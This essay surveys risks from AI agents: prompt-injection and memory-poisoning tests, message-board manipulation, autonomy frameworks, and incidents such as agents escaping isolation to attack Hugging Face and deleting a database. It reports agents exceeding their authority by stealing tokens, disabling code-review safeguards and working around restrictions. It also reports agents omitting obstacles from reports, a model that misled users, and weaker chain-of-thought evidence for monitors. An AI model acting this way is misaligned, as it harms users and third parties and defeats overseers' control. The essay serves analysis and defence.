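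In OpenAI's own tests of indirect injection, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 3.77 per cent against GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.21 per cent against its successor, GPT-6 Astra, a factor of about 18. Attacks hidden in outside material still succeed more often than attacks that come directly from the user, which succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol about 0.05 per cent of the time, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). Other models in the same generation can also be much weaker than the best one. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports a result for GPT-6 Sol that implies a failure rate of 2.87 per cent, nearly 14 times Astra's.

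One reason for caution is that GPT-Red supplies both the training and the test, and a model trained against one attacker may resist that attacker better than it resists others. A public competition run by Gray Swan, a company that specialises in attacking AI systems, provides a partial check. In it, 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models. To succeed, they had to hijack the agent without the user noticing. No model resisted every attack, according to *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026). The competition was not wholly independent of the developers, since the paper on it by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) has co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, as well as from British and American government testing bodies.

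Gray Swan later tested OpenAI's models on coding, computer use and other tools, using 1,810 attacks selected from its 2026 competitions. The attacks aimed at harms such as data theft, destruction of data and unauthorised payments. OpenAI reports an estimated 27.0 per cent chance that at least one of 15 attempts at a scenario would succeed against GPT-5.6 Sol, and 8.5 per cent against GPT-6 Astra. That is roughly a threefold improvement, compared with eighteenfold on OpenAI's own test. The two tests measure different things, but the gap is consistent with some of Astra's progress being specific to GPT-Red.

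Anthropic's published results are lower still. On a Gray Swan test that also allowed 15 attempts, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.8 in 5.5 per cent of cases, Fable 5 in 2.8 per cent and Opus 5 in 2.0 per cent, according to The Decoder. Ranking the companies on these numbers would be risky, because each published its own and the attacks and safeguards may have differed. Safeguards can matter a lot. VentureBeat reported that attackers hijacked Anthropic's browser agent, running on Opus 4.8, 31 per cent of the time before its safeguards engaged.

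Anthropic reported no successful attacks on Opus 5 in the browser across 129 scenarios. A statistical rule of thumb is that after n independent trials without a success, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3/n, which here is about 2.3 per cent. The result is very good, but it is consistent both with a browser agent that is immune and with one that fails once in a hundred scenarios.

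A new version of a model isn't necessarily safer than the last. OpenAI replaced Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the company had to adjust the new models after seeing them become less resistant to jailbreaks, in which users try to talk a model out of its rules. Jailbreaks and indirect injection are different attacks, so this doesn't establish that resistance to injection fell too, but it is a reason to test each version instead of assuming that the previous one's score still applies.

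### Why a low rate can still mean a high risk

An attacker can usually try more than once. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the agent resists all n of them with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^n. The table applies this formula to the results of OpenAI's own tests.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
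|---|---|---|---|
| 3.77% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 32% | 98% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.21% (GPT-6 Astra) | 2% | 19% | 88% |

An attacker would have an even chance of success after about 18 attempts against Sol and about 330 against Astra. That improvement matters if each attempt is expensive, but sending 330 emails costs almost nothing.

However, real attempts are not independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attackers succeeded against an older Anthropic model 4.7 per cent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 per cent with ten and 63 per cent with a hundred. Starting from 4.7 per cent, the formula predicts 38 per cent after ten attempts, which is close, and 99 per cent after a hundred, which is far too high.

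The likely explanation is that some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. If attackers had a 7.5 per cent chance of success per attempt in 63 per cent of the scenarios and no chance in the rest, the expected results would be about 4.7, 34 and 63 per cent, almost exactly what the test found. Other mixtures might fit as well, but for any given average success rate, variation between scenarios lowers the share in which a repeated attack eventually succeeds. The 88 per cent figure for Astra is therefore an illustration, and the true figure for a fixed set of scenarios is probably lower.

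A skilled attacker, however, can increase the risk by learning from each failure, so that p can rise from one attempt to the next. An attacker can also rehearse on a private copy of the agent and send victims only the wording that worked, which could have a success rate far above 0.21 per cent.

Benchmark rates also differ from rates in the field because they leave out how often agents encounter attacks. Suppose an agent reads 50 emails a day from outsiders, one in 10,000 contains an injection, and 0.21 per cent of those injections succeed. Its user would face about a 0.4 per cent chance of a successful attack in a year, and 10 million such users would face about 38,000 successful attacks a year in total. If the attacks weren't independent, the expected total would be the same, but many could happen close together. These estimates depend on the one-in-10,000 figure, which is an assumption.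 A real estimate would need data on how many attacks reach agents and how those attacks compare with the ones selected for a benchmark.

### Planted memories and messages from other agents

A poisoned memory is hard to recognise because a saved note often doesn't show where its content came from. When the agent first read the email, a label identified it as an outsider's text, but a summary in the agent's own words looks like something it learned for itself. A harness can reduce this problem by storing the source of each note.

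Standing instructions are an even more valuable target than notes, because an attacker who altered them with one email would not need to send another. Willison (2026) discussed an assistant, running on Claude Opus 4.6, that received emails from people trying to extract a secret. Its rules forbade it to reveal credentials, run code from emails or send data to outside services on the basis of an email. They also forbade it to change the files that described its character and working instructions.

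A company's shared documents can serve as a common memory in the same way. Many systems search a knowledge base or shared drive for relevant documents before answering a question. Sublime Security warns that an attacker who can edit one of those documents can put instructions into the answers. The attacker then reaches every employee whose question brings up that document.

Messages from other agents are another source of outside instructions, and OpenAI has begun to test how its models respond to them. In one test, an agent had a browsing task and no internet connection, but it could reach a simulated message board. OpenAI had filled the board with messages encouraging improper behaviour, such as disclosing private information, promising future favours or approving illicit access. Nobody had asked the agent to use the board. GPT-5.6 Sol engaged with it in 84 per cent of samples and followed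 the improper instructions in 52 per cent. GPT-6 Astra engaged with it in 27 per cent and followed the instructions in none.

OpenAI repeatedly revised the test to provoke this behaviour, so 52 per cent is not an estimate of how often Sol would obey another agent in normal use. Astra's zero is encouraging but covers only one kind of setting. OpenAI notes that its current measurements exclude agents working for the same user in the same Codex harness, although it had noticed such agents communicating in internal tests. These agents could be a harder case because they often have good reasons to cooperate. If one has read a malicious email, its request to the others may look like part of their normal work.

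### Better training or limits outside the model

Some of the evidence above suggests that training could make injection rare enough to tolerate. Attack rates have fallen quickly, and training can help in situations that no designer foresaw, without removing any of the agent's tools. Willison, who has warned about injection for years, wrote in June that the laboratories' efforts appeared to make these attacks much harder. About 6,000 attempts on the assistant with the secret had failed. He still advised against using such a system where an injection could cause irreversible damage, because 6,000 failures do not guarantee that the next attempt will fail. By the 3/n rule, that many failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 0.05 per cent, and the rate could be higher if later attackers are better than the earlier ones.

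Limits outside the model give firmer protection. Nylas, which makes email software for developers, advises them to enforce a list of approved recipients in their own code, so that the limit holds even if an injection changes the model's behavior. Developers can also build agents that separate instructions from outside data, though these designs restrict what the agent can do.

How well such limits work depends on how well the designer anticipates the attack. Superhuman had a list of approved sites, and the data leaked through one of them. A recipient list that approved everyone at the company could have let the October invoice reach accounts payable, because the fraudster wanted it sent to a colleague. To stop that email, the model, a second system or a person would have to judge its content.

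A more resistant model reduces the chance that an attack succeeds, while a payment limit reduces the loss when one does. In the October invoice example, suppose the agent can pay the full $88,000 and attacks succeed 0.21 per cent of the time, as in OpenAI's tests of Astra. The average loss is then about $185 per attack. With Sol's rate of 3.77 per cent but a firm limit of $500, the average loss is about $19, roughly a tenth as much. Using both the stronger model and the limit reduces it to about $1. These figures assume that the limit covers everything the attacker can make the agent spend, including repeat payments and payments made by scripts.

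Training alone is therefore a poor substitute for a spending limit, which is easy to add. Confidential files are harder to protect with a limit, because a single disclosure can do all the damage. Instead, the user can keep the agent from accessing those files while it reads text from strangers, as the Rule of Two recommends, or block every route by which it could send them out. If a task makes both impossible, the user is relying on the model's training and on whoever reviews its actions.

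## Harm without an outside attacker

An agent can pay the wrong supplier even when no one is trying to deceive it. It may misread the request, or understand it but exceed its authority because an extra step helps finish the job. Training a model to resist injected instructions helps with neither problem, because neither is caused by such instructions.

### How an ordinary request goes wrong

Suppose the bookkeeper at the small firm tells the invoice agent to "clear the old invoices". She could mean pay them or delete them, and a new employee would probably ask which. An agent that acts on the more likely meaning without asking will usually be right, and it saves time, which is much of the reason for using one. But when it is wrong, it may have paid or deleted every invoice in the folder before anyone checks.

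Other mistakes happen when an agent treats anything the user has not explicitly and unambiguously prohibited as allowed. OpenAI traces most misaligned behaviour in its coding agents to this permissive reading of instructions, combined with eagerness to finish the task. No user can list every prohibition such an agent would need. For example, a bookkeeper who sets a $500 limit does not think to add that the agent must not sign contracts.

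The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government testing body, measured how an explicit prohibition affects an agent's behaviour. It gave GPT-6 Astra difficult cybersecurity exercises in a simulation where earlier attempts had failed and someone appeared to have left internet access on by accident. When the rules did not mention the internet, Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12 per cent). When the rules excluded the internet more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. Astra often considered in its reasoning whether an action was within scope, and often asked for permission, but it sometimes went ahead when the only replies were automated messages. It also frequently considered that the setting might be simulated, and UK AISI could not tell how much that influenced its behaviour. The results still suggest that a clear rule can greatly reduce such actions,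 provided that someone foresees the need for it.

An agent can also lose a rule it once had. A model can read only a limited amount of text at a time, so in a long session the harness may replace older messages with a summary, a step called compaction. In *Ensuring proper AI security controls*, the programmer Patrick Lambert (2026) warns that instructions may be lost in compaction, and that a model may interpret something the user says later as cancelling them.

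OpenAI tested a related problem in dots. Each episode had an initial task, five or ten related tasks, and a final one, all in the same simulated environment. The limits on the agent often changed between tasks without the user saying so, and the agent had to work out the new limits from business records, earlier decisions and common sense. It exceeded them in 8.6 per cent of the seven-task episodes and 19.7 per cent of the twelve-task ones. None of the violations was severe. Typically, the agent carried information from one task into an unrelated one.

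If every task carried the same independent chance of a violation, a rate of 8.6 per cent over seven tasks would become about 14 per cent over twelve. The observed rate was higher, which suggests that the risk per task grows as the history gets longer. However, OpenAI does not say how many episodes it ran, and setting an explicit budget for the model's reasoning improved the twelve-task result. In another test, dots responded correctly in all 17 episodes in which a permission explicitly changed partway through a task. By the 3/n rule, 17 successes are still consistent with a failure rate of up to about 18 per cent.

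### Working around an obstacle

Agents regularly run into login pages, error messages and files they do not have permission to open. A person who could not open a file might get around the restriction by asking a colleague for a copy. That is acceptable if the restriction just happened to block one way of getting the information, but not if it was meant to keep the person from seeing it. An agent can rarely tell from an error message which is the case.

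OpenAI tests whether agents respect warnings by placing them in a simulated workplace just after they have run into a restriction. The agent should accept the restriction. At the highest reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol instead looked for another way to do the task in 64 per cent of runs, and Astra did so in 19 per cent. OpenAI built the test after Astra's training had finished, so Astra was not trained on it.

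The result measures how often a model works around a barrier once it has met one, not how often an agent breaks a rule in everyday tasks, many of which involve no barrier. Most of the situations were also low-stakes, and OpenAI switched off its other safeguards, many of which would plausibly have stopped the workarounds. Even so, one run in five is a lot for the better of the two models. Astra did much better when the refusal was explicit. In a similar test, an automated reviewer blocked an action and told the model not to try anything like it, and Astra never tried to get round the block.

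OpenAI found no sign that Astra tries to get past more barriers when it has longer to work. Across simulated deadlines ranging from four minutes to a year, the share of runs with unwanted persistence stayed between 15.0 and 17.2 per cent. The one-year result is weak evidence, since Astra spent less simulated time on its tasks in that setting and may have done less.

### Mistakes in simulated workplaces

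OpenAI's broadest test of unintended harm used simulated office software for messaging, email, web browsing, project management and sales. The tasks were deliberately difficult, with ambiguous instructions, similar files or records, and complicated permissions, but each could be completed safely. OpenAI ran each model with and without the confirmation policy that users get by default, which requires approval for actions such as certain messages and purchases.

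Each cell in the table shows the percentage of unwanted outcomes, first without the policy and then with it. Terra and Luna are cheaper models from the same family as Sol.

| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any misaligned outcome | 19.7 → 7.2 | 13.5 → 5.7 | 18.8 → 8.0 | 3.4 → 3.0 |
| Unauthorised transactions | 33.5 → 5.3 | 24.6 → 4.6 | 38.0 → 7.4 | 6.8 → 4.3 |
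| Data exfiltration | 15.4 → 8.5 | 9.6 → 4.6 | 14.1 → 8.8 | 4.3 → 4.5 |
| Destructive action | 2.4 → 0.0 | 2.4 → 0.0 | 2.9 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
| Service disruption | 0.6 → 0.6 | 0.6 → 0.3 | 0.8 → 1.0 | 0.0 → 0.3 |
| Security weakening | 7.3 → 2.1 | 4.7 → 0.3 | 8.1 → 1.9 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
| Unauthorised external communication | 15.6 → 7.3 | 10.6 → 6.6 | 12.9 → 8.4 | 1.7 → 1.4 |
| Circumventing restrictions | 0.4 → 0.0 | 0.4 → 0.4 | 0.4 → 0.2 | 0.0 → 0.0 |

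Without the policy, the most common failure for every model was unauthorised spending, which occurred in 38.0 per cent of cases for Sol and 6.8 per cent for Astra. Sol communicated externally without authorisation in 12.9 per cent of cases and Astra in 1.7 per cent. A more capable model is not necessarily more restrained, however. Sol was the flagship of its family, but the cheaper Terra did better in most categories.

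Adding the policy to Sol cut its rate of unauthorised transactions to 7.4 per cent, close to Astra's rate without the policy. Astra's rate with the policy was 4.3 per cent, so the gap between the models was narrower when both had it. The written policy therefore reduced unauthorised transactions about as much as switching from Sol to Astra did, and doing both reduced them only a little further.

The policy did not reduce Astra's data exfiltration, which was 4.3 per cent without it and 4.5 per cent with it. The table gives no sample sizes, so the slight increase could be chance. A likely reason the policy didn't help is that an agent can disclose confidential data during a routine task without noticing, for example by attaching the wrong one of two similar files, and so wouldn't know to ask first. With a purchase, it is more obvious when to stop and ask.

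Sol's rate of unauthorised transactions is twice its overall rate of misaligned outcomes, so OpenAI must have calculated the categories over different sets of tasks, and 38.0 per cent is not a share of everything Sol did. Astra's 4.3 per cent rate of unauthorised purchases comes from confusing test tasks and will not apply to an ordinary user's shopping. If one purchase in 200 were as confusing as those tasks and the rest were safe, the rate would be about two in 10,000. Nobody has published the real proportion of confusing tasks, so the results are better for comparing models than for predicting losses.

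OpenAI later tested Astra on a harder selection of these tasks, using the dots harness and a confirmation policy written for dots. OpenAI reported severe misalignment in 0.84 per cent of cases. This figure counts only severe outcomes, so it is not comparable with the 3.0 per cent in the table.

### Overwritten files and everyday coding

People often edit a file while an agent is working on it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a test that planted user changes and data in the workspace, which a careless agent would overwrite. GPT-5.5 scored 0.88 out of 1 for avoiding this, while the GPT-5.6 models Sol, Terra and Luna scored 0.83, 0.81 and 0.73. OpenAI had given earlier models extra warnings in their instructions but trained the GPT-5.6 models to work without them, which may explain the small drop.

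An agent that did nothing would get full marks for avoidance, so OpenAI also scored whether the model completed the task correctly without overwriting anything. GPT-5.5 and Sol both scored 0.44, Terra 0.37 and Luna 0.32. The tasks were hard, and much of the gap between this score and the avoidance score comes from runs in which the agent preserved the user's work but failed the task. Every workspace contained something to overwrite, so the test does not measure how often agents encounter that risk.

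OpenAI's simulation of coding work is closer to ordinary use. It used 54,218 past tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex. The last reply was removed from each conversation, and Sol and Astra each wrote a new one, including any actions, while another model simulated the tools' responses. An automated monitor graded the behaviour from 0 to 4. Grade 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking or uploading sensitive files to an unapproved service.

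Astra received 34 grade 3 flags (0.063 per cent of tasks) and Sol received 73 (0.135 per cent). Neither received a grade 4 flag, which is for behaviour that is part of a broader misaligned plan. Less serious flags were far more common, at 13.62 per cent of tasks for Astra and 19.46 per cent for Sol. However, Astra was flagged more often than Sol for searching for credentials.

In one of the flagged cases, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra took a secret access token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages as that service. In another, a user asked for emergency changes, and Astra altered a safeguard that allowed only reviewed code to go live. A third user wanted test accounts in a trial workspace. The normal route didn't allow this, so Astra used administrative access to add them directly to the database. The fourth user asked for an hourly helper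 to fix failing code checks. Astra gave the helper every available permission in the connected services and turned off approval for individual actions, creating a second agent with more authority and autonomy than anyone had requested.

All four users wanted the result Astra was trying to produce, which makes this kind of overreach hard to notice. A user who sees that the duplicate notifications have stopped has little reason to check which token the agent used.

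At Astra's rate, a programmer who gave an agent 5,000 such tasks a year would see about three grade-3 actions. This estimate is rough at best, because OpenAI's employees may use Codex differently from other people and the simulation covered only the last reply in each conversation. The simulation was also imperfect. A judging model asked to pick the real record from a pair chose the simulated Astra version 42.6 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected if the two were indistinguishable.

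The monitor judged behaviour from the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting. OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information there, so some of the fall in flags from Sol to Astra could be because the monitor had less evidence. Astra also mentioned the possibility of a test in 9.6 per cent of tasks, against 2.8 per cent for Sol. When OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model had done so, Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer serious flags, but this check misses tasks in which a model suspected a test without writing it down.

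### Uneven progress and incomplete reports

Newer models have sometimes overreached more than older ones. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 went beyond the user's intent more often than GPT-5.5, although rarely in absolute terms. GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in the company's tests, but OpenAI cancelled its planned successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in September 2026. *OpenAI cancels launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after critical security issues* (Kitson, 2026) reports that OpenAI's head of safety systems told the BBC the model occasionally misled users about its activities or acted without prior approval. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) adds that people had expected the model to be much better at working without human help. Internal testing caught the problem before the model reached the public. The cancellation also suggests that a developer can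 make a model better at working alone without making it better at staying within its instructions.

Misleading reports make overreach more harmful, because a user who doesn't know about an action cannot reverse it. OpenAI gave models tasks that normally require a web search, disabled the search tool, and checked whether the final answer mentioned that the tool was unavailable. Sol failed to mention it in 77.8 per cent of cases and Astra in 1.6 per cent. This improvement also did not fully carry over to the two GPT-6.2 models, released in November. They did about as well as Astra on most alignment tests, but Mowshowitz notes that they were more likely to leave known obstacles out of their reports.

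### A deleted database and a deleted inbox

Tests do not establish what a model will do with real accounts and data. In April 2026 a company's founder said that an agent in the code editor Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus, had deleted the live database the company's service ran on. Lambert writes that the agent also deleted all the backups, in a single call to the company's cloud provider. It therefore had the authority to delete both, with no check outside the model, such as a confirmation step for deletions or separate credentials for the backups.

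The agent had rules, and Live Science's headline quoted its statement that it had violated every principle it was given. Such a statement is poor evidence of what went wrong, because a model asked to explain a mistake generates a plausible explanation whether or not it matches the cause.

In February, an OpenClaw agent deleted Summer Yue's email despite her instruction to confirm first and her later order to stop. Nothing outside the model enforced either one. She lost 200 emails, according to a TechBriefly headline. Compaction, which shortens an agent's earlier context, could explain how the first instruction disappeared, but not why the agent ignored a fresh order to stop. A stop button that cuts off the agent's access would have worked however the model interpreted her messages.

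### The Hugging Face break-in

The largest incident, in July 2026, began while OpenAI's agents were working on ExploitGym, a hacking test in which an agent must break into a practice target and retrieve a hidden piece of text called a flag. The agents were authorized to attack only their own targets. According to the trade news site Cybersecurity Dive, OpenAI had given them neither internet access nor a way to communicate with one another, but they obtained both by exploiting the company's research systems. The isolation was too weak to contain agents whose task was to break into things.

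According to an account published by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, one agent used an improvised message board on the evening of 8 July to ask for help with an impossible exercise. Over the next five days, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They used login details left exposed on the public internet and gained the ability to run their own code on several of the company's servers.

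No person had asked the agents to do any of this. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents' main motive was to learn how the automated scorer worked, not to steal the answers. Some agents risked failing their own exercise by running experiments to gather information for the others. The investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models, and OpenAI set the dates the inquiry covered.

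OpenAI responded by promising tighter limits on internet access, stronger isolation and more monitoring of agents' reasoning. It also built a test from the hardest ExploitGym problems, with a second flag planted in the surrounding systems, which were off limits. Sol made a substantial attack on those systems in 55.4 per cent of runs. Astra never did, and it solved the assigned problem legitimately in 1.3 per cent of runs. The problems were far harder than most users' tasks, and the test covered only two planted services, so the result does not guarantee that Astra would stay within its limits when handling email or purchases.

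### Other tests in which agents went out of bounds

UK AISI reported a separate incident from late July. It examined 122 test runs and found 19 actions outside the permitted scope, in 10 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Most came from one sustained line of activity by a single agent, so the 19 actions were not all independent failures.

In October, agents taking part in an outside evaluation probed the website of Epoch AI, a research group, and impersonated its staff. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events involving the company Trajectory Labs and reports that the agents accessed no private data. *Where the check lives* (Foma, 2026), a blog post written by an AI agent, reports that forty agents were given an impossible task and ordered never to stop or conclude that it was impossible. In three hours they exchanged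 487 messages and made 36,411 calls to a decoy service. They had no authority over Epoch's site, but nothing kept them away from it, and their orders forbade giving up, which was the one correct response.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face had been assigned hacking tasks, and both they and the agents that probed Epoch's site were working on difficult or impossible problems, so the incidents are weak evidence of how often an email or shopping agent would behave this way. They are better evidence about containment, because OpenAI tried to isolate its agents and failed.

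### Harm to other people and deliberate misuse

A user can accept the risk that an agent will delete their own files, but cannot accept risks on behalf of a website's owner. In *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) found agents using aggressive methods to collect public data from government sites, sometimes against the sites' explicit policies. The researchers identified two crude hacking attempts, against a US Department of Education database and Canada's national library and archives, both of which failed. They found no case of an agent obtaining anything not already public.

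The New York Times, as quoted by Willison (2026), reported that Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a State Department website, which the department did not process. The Wikimedia Foundation found that OpenAI's agents had made unauthorised edits to its wikis. The damage in each case was small, but the people who had to find the activity and clean up after it had not chosen to use an agent.

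Some users intend to cause harm. A fraudster can have an agent write forged invoices, tailor each one to its recipient and answer the replies. A spammer can do much the same with unwanted advertising. Measures that protect an honest user don't protect the victims in these cases. If the agent needs confirmation before it sends an invoice, the fraudster can give it, and a spending limit protects the fraudster's own money.

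The agent's provider can train the model to refuse harmful requests, and can monitor and close accounts. OpenAI reports that Astra handles requests to help with fraud more safely than Sol did. In a test of its hacking safeguards, the system blocked 87.5 per cent of high-risk activity in the dots harness. A determined user can rephrase a blocked request or switch to a model with weaker safeguards, so recipients still need their own defences, such as spam filters and a phone call to the supplier before paying into a new account.

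## Levels of autonomy and how to assign them

An agent that asks for approval before every step saves its user little work, but one that never asks can delete every email in an inbox before anyone notices. Engineers have been describing the options between these extremes since the 1970s, usually as numbered levels.

### From undersea vehicles to cars

In a 1978 report on operating undersea vehicles remotely, MIT engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank listed ten ways for a person and a computer to share a job. At level 1 the person makes every decision. At level 5 the computer chooses an action and carries it out if the person approves. At level 6 it gives the person time to stop it before acting, and at level 7 it acts and then reports what it did. At level 10 the computer decides whether to do the job at all and whether to tell anyone. A shopping agent that asks before it pays is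 at level 5, and one that only sends a receipt afterwards is at level 7.

Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens added in 2000 that the level can differ between stages of the same task. Their four stages are gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. An email agent could handle the first two on its own and let the user choose the reply.

The best-known autonomy scale is for driving. SAE International, an engineering standards body, defines six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (the car drives itself under all conditions). At level 2 the driver must stay engaged throughout. At level 3 the car does all the driving under certain conditions, but the driver must be ready to take over. At level 4 the car needs no driver as long as its conditions hold. *Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI* (Reavis, 2026) credits this scale with giving regulators, manufacturers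 and insurers a common language. Reavis, who heads the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, suggests something similar for AI agents. But it is less clear what a single level would describe for an agent, since it may sort mail one minute and transfer money the next, while a car only drives.

### Five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, classifies agents by the role left to the user. The essay follows one imaginary agent through five levels. The agent has the same model, tools and computer at each level, and the same request: to explain how generative AI has affected the American economy since 2022.

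At level 1 the user is an operator who plans the research and does most of it. The agent helps on demand, for instance by summarising a report or completing a line of code. It may suggest a step, but it does nothing until the user agrees. The user controls the whole workflow and can ignore the agent at any point.

At level 2 the user is a collaborator, and the user and the agent both plan and act. The agent drafts a plan, and the user edits it and keeps some of the tasks, such as data analysis. The two then work in parallel. The agent reports its progress and asks for help when it gets stuck, for example at a paywall. The user can edit the agent's work directly or take over any of its tasks.

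At level 3, the user acts as a consultant. The agent plans and acts for long periods, and asks the user for preferences and expert knowledge, such as which part of the literature to examine more closely. The user can pause the agent, comment and request changes, but may not be able to edit its output or take over.

At level 4 the user is an approver, who mostly says yes or no. The agent displays its plan without inviting comments. It consults the user only when it needs a password, cannot get past some other obstacle, or reaches an action the user marked beforehand as needing approval. A level 4 agent picks a format for a report and asks the user to confirm it, while a level 3 agent might ask what sort of report the user wants.

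At level 5 the user is an observer. The agent plans and acts without asking the user anything. If something blocks it, it keeps trying or finds another route. The user can read a log of its activity and switch it off, but cannot redirect it.

### Autonomy as a design choice

Feng and colleagues kept the model and tools fixed to show that a developer can choose an agent's level of autonomy. A very capable agent can consult its user before each action, and a simple one can run unattended. They give the example of an agent whose only tool is a calculator and which processes sums in the background all day. This agent is highly autonomous, although it can affect almost nothing.

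How much control a developer has over an agent's autonomy level depends on what enforces it. If the harness holds back every payment until the user clicks a button, the developer has fixed the level. If the model has to recognise consequential actions itself, the level depends partly on how well it can do so. Feng and colleagues list recognising such actions as an open problem. OpenAI's confirmation policy illustrates the difficulty, since it reduced Astra's unauthorised purchases but not its data leaks.

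Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates, which other developers and agents could read before dealing with an agent. An outside body, such as a government institute or a non-profit organisation, would certify the highest level at which the agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and surroundings. The developer would submit a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", an argument with evidence that the agent stays at or below the level claimed. The outside body would then run its own private tests. The developer would have to renew the certificate if a new tool or setting invalidated it.

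Renewal would be burdensome for general agents. Different users' dots have different tools, and OpenAI released a successor to the dots' underlying model within two months of the dots' launch.

The test that Feng and colleagues sketch for assigning a level measures how much help an agent needs to do well, rather than how far it will go without asking. The agent first attempts a set of tasks with no help, and it counts as level 5 if it reaches a chosen success rate. Otherwise, the testers add the kinds of help typical of level 4, then level 3, and so on until it succeeds. A careless agent that never asks for help and fails most of its tasks would miss level 5, even though it would behave like a level 5 agent in use. A certificate meant to cap autonomy would have to be based on what the agent does at the points where it should stop.

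### Profiles instead of a single level

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) gives each agent four ratings. Autonomy runs from A.0 to A.5 and follows the levels of driving automation. Efficacy combines how much the agent can change its environment with how much that environment matters to people. Goal complexity is higher for agents that can break a goal into many subgoals and balance them against one another. Generality is the range of tasks the agent can do. The paper rates four example agents on these scales.

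| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go | A.3 | E.1 | GC.2 | G.1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 without tools | A.2 | E.2 | GC.3 | G.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | A.3 | E.3 | GC.4 | G.3 |
| Waymo's self-driving car | A.4 | E.4 | GC.4 | G.2 |

AlphaGo and Claude have the same autonomy rating, so a regulator who looked only at that rating would treat them alike, even though AlphaGo can affect only a game and Claude could operate a computer.

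The efficacy rating suits payment agents less well. It divides environments into three types: simulated; "mediated", where a person has to turn the agent's output into a real effect; and physical, where the agent handles tangible objects. A bank transfer has a real effect without a human intermediary or a physical object, so it fits none of the three. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe the ratings as a first guide and suggest reversibility as a possible further dimension, which would help with payments.

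Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Compute-Sovereignty Capture*, a paper on AI agents that run military computing infrastructure, list five dimensions of autonomy. These are how long a task lasts, how many kinds of action the agent can take, how open its environment is, how much authority people have delegated to it, and whether it can create other agents. Because risk comes from combinations of these, the paper avoids a single number where it can. It does use five levels to describe its scenarios:

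- **A0:** the agent only makes recommendations.
- **A1:** it carries out transactions through pre-approved interfaces, within narrow quotas.
- **A2:** it performs multi-step tasks across services, with periodic checks by a person.
- **A3:** it changes live systems and delegates subtasks.
- **A4:** it can alter workflows, set up lasting services and change how other agents receive authority.

Sahoo and Shenk's main example has five agents, all at A3, and a program that the government has lawfully ordered to stop. With a set of emergency permissions in force, no agent could restart the program alone, but 10 of the 31 possible groups could. In one pair, a scheduling agent made a standby copy that the stop order did not cover, and an agent responsible for keeping services running then started the copy. Sahoo and Shenk worked this out by hand for one invented system, so it doesn't show how often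 such things happen. But checking each agent's level separately would clearly have missed the danger in this case.

### What a single number leaves out

*Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) defines six levels of autonomy for coding agents, L0 to L5. It notes that the same agent may be at L2 when a programmer approves each change and at L4 when it works unattended in the cloud. From L3 up, the agent runs commands, so a flaw can affect the programmer's own machine. At L4 a person reviews only the finished result, so a flaw can reach shared systems before anyone has checked the work.

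Levels also vary by task. In *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report from a team that used AI agents to help build an AI model, nine team members each rated 11 kinds of work. The report puts experiments and deployment at the fourth of five levels, but the design of learning algorithms at the second. These ratings are one team's opinions of its own work. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) reports a similar pattern from interviews, with some organisations letting AI write and review code while people keep control of a system's overall structure.

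An agent's level of autonomy can also drift with use. A user who has approved several hundred payments may stop reading the requests, and an agent assigned level 4 is then close to level 5 in practice. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) therefore treats a vendor's certificate as insufficient for classifying an agent in use. It looks for signs that people are checking, such as how long they take over approvals and how often they edit or reject a proposal. Autonomy certificates would need similar evidence, because testing the agent a developer submits doesn't show how its future users will behave.

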